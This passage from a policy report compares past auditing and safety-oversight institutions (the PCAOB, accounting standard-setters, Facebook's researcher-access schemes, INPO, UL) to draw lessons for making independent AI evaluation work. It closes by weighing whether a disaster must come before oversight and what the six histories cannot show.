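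The law gave the PCAOB powers and funding that other bodies in the table took decades to get or never got. Firms must register with it before they can audit a public company. It inspects the largest firms every year, can demand their working papers, and can fine them or bar them from auditing. Its inspections of the four biggest firms began in 2003. Public companies must fund it through a fee, so audit firms can't cut off its money, as the profession did to an earlier oversight body in 2000. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

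The PCAOB's recent history shows the weakness of this model. Its chair resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million and the chair's pay by 52%, as Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* reported. The SEC's chairman said that the compulsory fee "functions as a tax", according to Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Although a smaller budget may be good management, an administration that found a similarly built AI audit board inconvenient could use the same powers to replace its chair and cut its budget, even if the board were safe from developers' threats to stop paying.

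Gadinis prefers the way international accounting rules became independent. In 1973, accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write the rules, and for a quarter of a century it was "a club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the rule-makers became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments but not the rules. California could put the same pressure on the developers' planned standards body by refusing to accept its certificates until the developers gave up control of it. The change took 28 years in accounting, though mostly because nobody pressed for it earlier.

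### Facebook and the researchers

Researchers who study social media could not buy the product and test it, as car safety researchers can, and no law gave them access to the companies' data. In April 2018 Facebook was in trouble because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Facebook promised to share data with outside academics through a new body, Social Science One, led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. Charitable foundations would pay for the research, and Facebook would have no veto over what the academics published. On paper, this arrangement was about as independent as the best AI evaluations of 2026.

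Facebook delivered the data late. It said it had to solve difficult privacy problems first, a fair concern after Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. In February 2020 Facebook released figures on about 38 million web links that people had shared, with random noise added to protect individual users.

The data also left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company could not identify. Facebook admitted this in September 2021, after Fabio Giglietto, a researcher in Italy, found the error by comparing the data with a separate report Facebook had published. By then other researchers had used the data for more than a year. Nobody has shown that Facebook did this deliberately, and an honest mistake is more worrying in one way, because a company's good faith would not have prevented it. AI evaluators who rely on a developer's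 records need independent figures to check them against, which they seldom have.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, researchers at New York University, tried to study political ads on Facebook without the company's cooperation. They asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, along with information on why they were shown each one. The team published the results in a database called the Ad Observatory. In October 2020 Facebook told them to stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also ended their access to its archive of political ads and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts.

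Facebook said the extension collected people's data without permission and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the commission replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, but Facebook kept the accounts closed. AI researchers who test public models without an agreement also risk losing their accounts.

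Facebook later worked with academics on a large study of the 2020 American election. Michael Wagner, the independent observer the project appointed, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" in the journal *Science*. Most AI evaluations are likewise independent only to the extent that the developer allows.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has since given researchers the right to apply to a national regulator for non-public social media data on certain risks. The regulator decides whether they qualify. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It is too early to tell how well the new right works. Researchers gained it through legislation more than seven years after Cambridge Analytica's exposure, when the companies' voluntary schemes had already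 disappointed them.

### Does a disaster have to come first?

People often say that an industry gets serious oversight only after a disaster. Koivula and Tlaie use the story of the Mannheim brewery to argue that AI should be an exception, with trusted institutions in place before its first catastrophe.

INPO and the PCAOB are good evidence for the claim. Nuclear utilities operated separately before the Three Mile Island accident, and nine months after it they had founded INPO as a common inspectorate. The US Navy, which the National Commission also studied, took only 54 days to set up a new safety system after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. It has not lost a submarine certified under that system.

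UL, IIHS and FSC suggest that an oversight body can be founded without a catastrophe. In UL's case, Chicago's insurers remembered the great fire of 1871, but they hired Merrill to prevent a fire at the fair, before anything had gone wrong there. IIHS was a response to steady deaths and claims, which cost its founders money every year, rather than to a single disaster. FSC grew out of gradual deforestation and public campaigns. Even the Mannheim explosion, which killed one man, was smaller than what people usually mean by a catastrophe.

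Disasters do not reliably lead an industry to found an oversight body. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Congress passed a new law and Exxon overhauled its own safety management. But the industry soon forgot its promises to fund research on cleaning up spills, and neither companies nor regulators did enough to apply the lessons to offshore drilling. When the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in 2010, the oil industry still had no equivalent of the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the National Commission that investigated the disaster recommended creating one.

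The claim holds up better for bodies that can inspect companies from the inside, whether or not the companies want it. INPO and the PCAOB can inspect every company in their industry this way, and each was founded after a disaster. The bodies founded without a disaster tested products that they could buy or that manufacturers sent them, or inspected forests whose managers had volunteered. This makes sense, because companies lose far more when outsiders read their records than when outsiders test their products. If the pattern holds, AI evaluators can become influential testers of released models without a catastrophe, but will find it much harder to win the right to inspect training and internal use.

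The Hugging Face attack may have been enough of a shock to get an oversight body founded. It killed nobody, yet within four months METR had desks at Anthropic and California had published a plan for compulsory audits. But progress can still be slow after such a shock. The Mannheim association was founded after an explosion, with 22 founders and the government's support, and still waited more than two years for enough members to pay an engineer. California's plan depends on the legislature acting while people still remember the summer of 2026.

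Waiting for a serious AI disaster before founding an inspectorate would be a poor strategy. Nuclear power survived Three Mile Island, which released little radiation, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had years to learn from its own mistakes. A serious AI disaster might leave less time to found an inspectorate, or lead a frightened government to create one in a few weeks and exclude outsiders.

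### Limits of six histories

All six bodies lasted, so they can't be used to estimate how often new oversight bodies fail. They also differ so much in country, century and technology that almost any lesson will fit some of them. The pattern about inside access rests mainly on INPO and the PCAOB, so one more case could overturn it.

The organisations wrote much of this history themselves, and they have reason to make their founding look timely and their work effective. For example, UL Research Institutes' *Our History* states that the 1893 fair ran without a major electrical fire. Underwriters Laboratories' longer history adds that small electrical fires persisted, and that twelve firemen died that summer in a fire at the fair's cold storage building, which had a badly designed smokestack. Both accounts may be accurate, but the shorter one makes the fair seem much safer.

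Merrill's career shows how easily a failed attempt to found an oversight body can go unrecorded. Before he went to Chicago, he urged his employer, the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, to test electrical equipment before the public could buy it, but the board turned him down. If Chicago's insurers had hired somebody else the following year, he would probably have remained an inspector in Boston, and no history of safety testing would mention his proposal.
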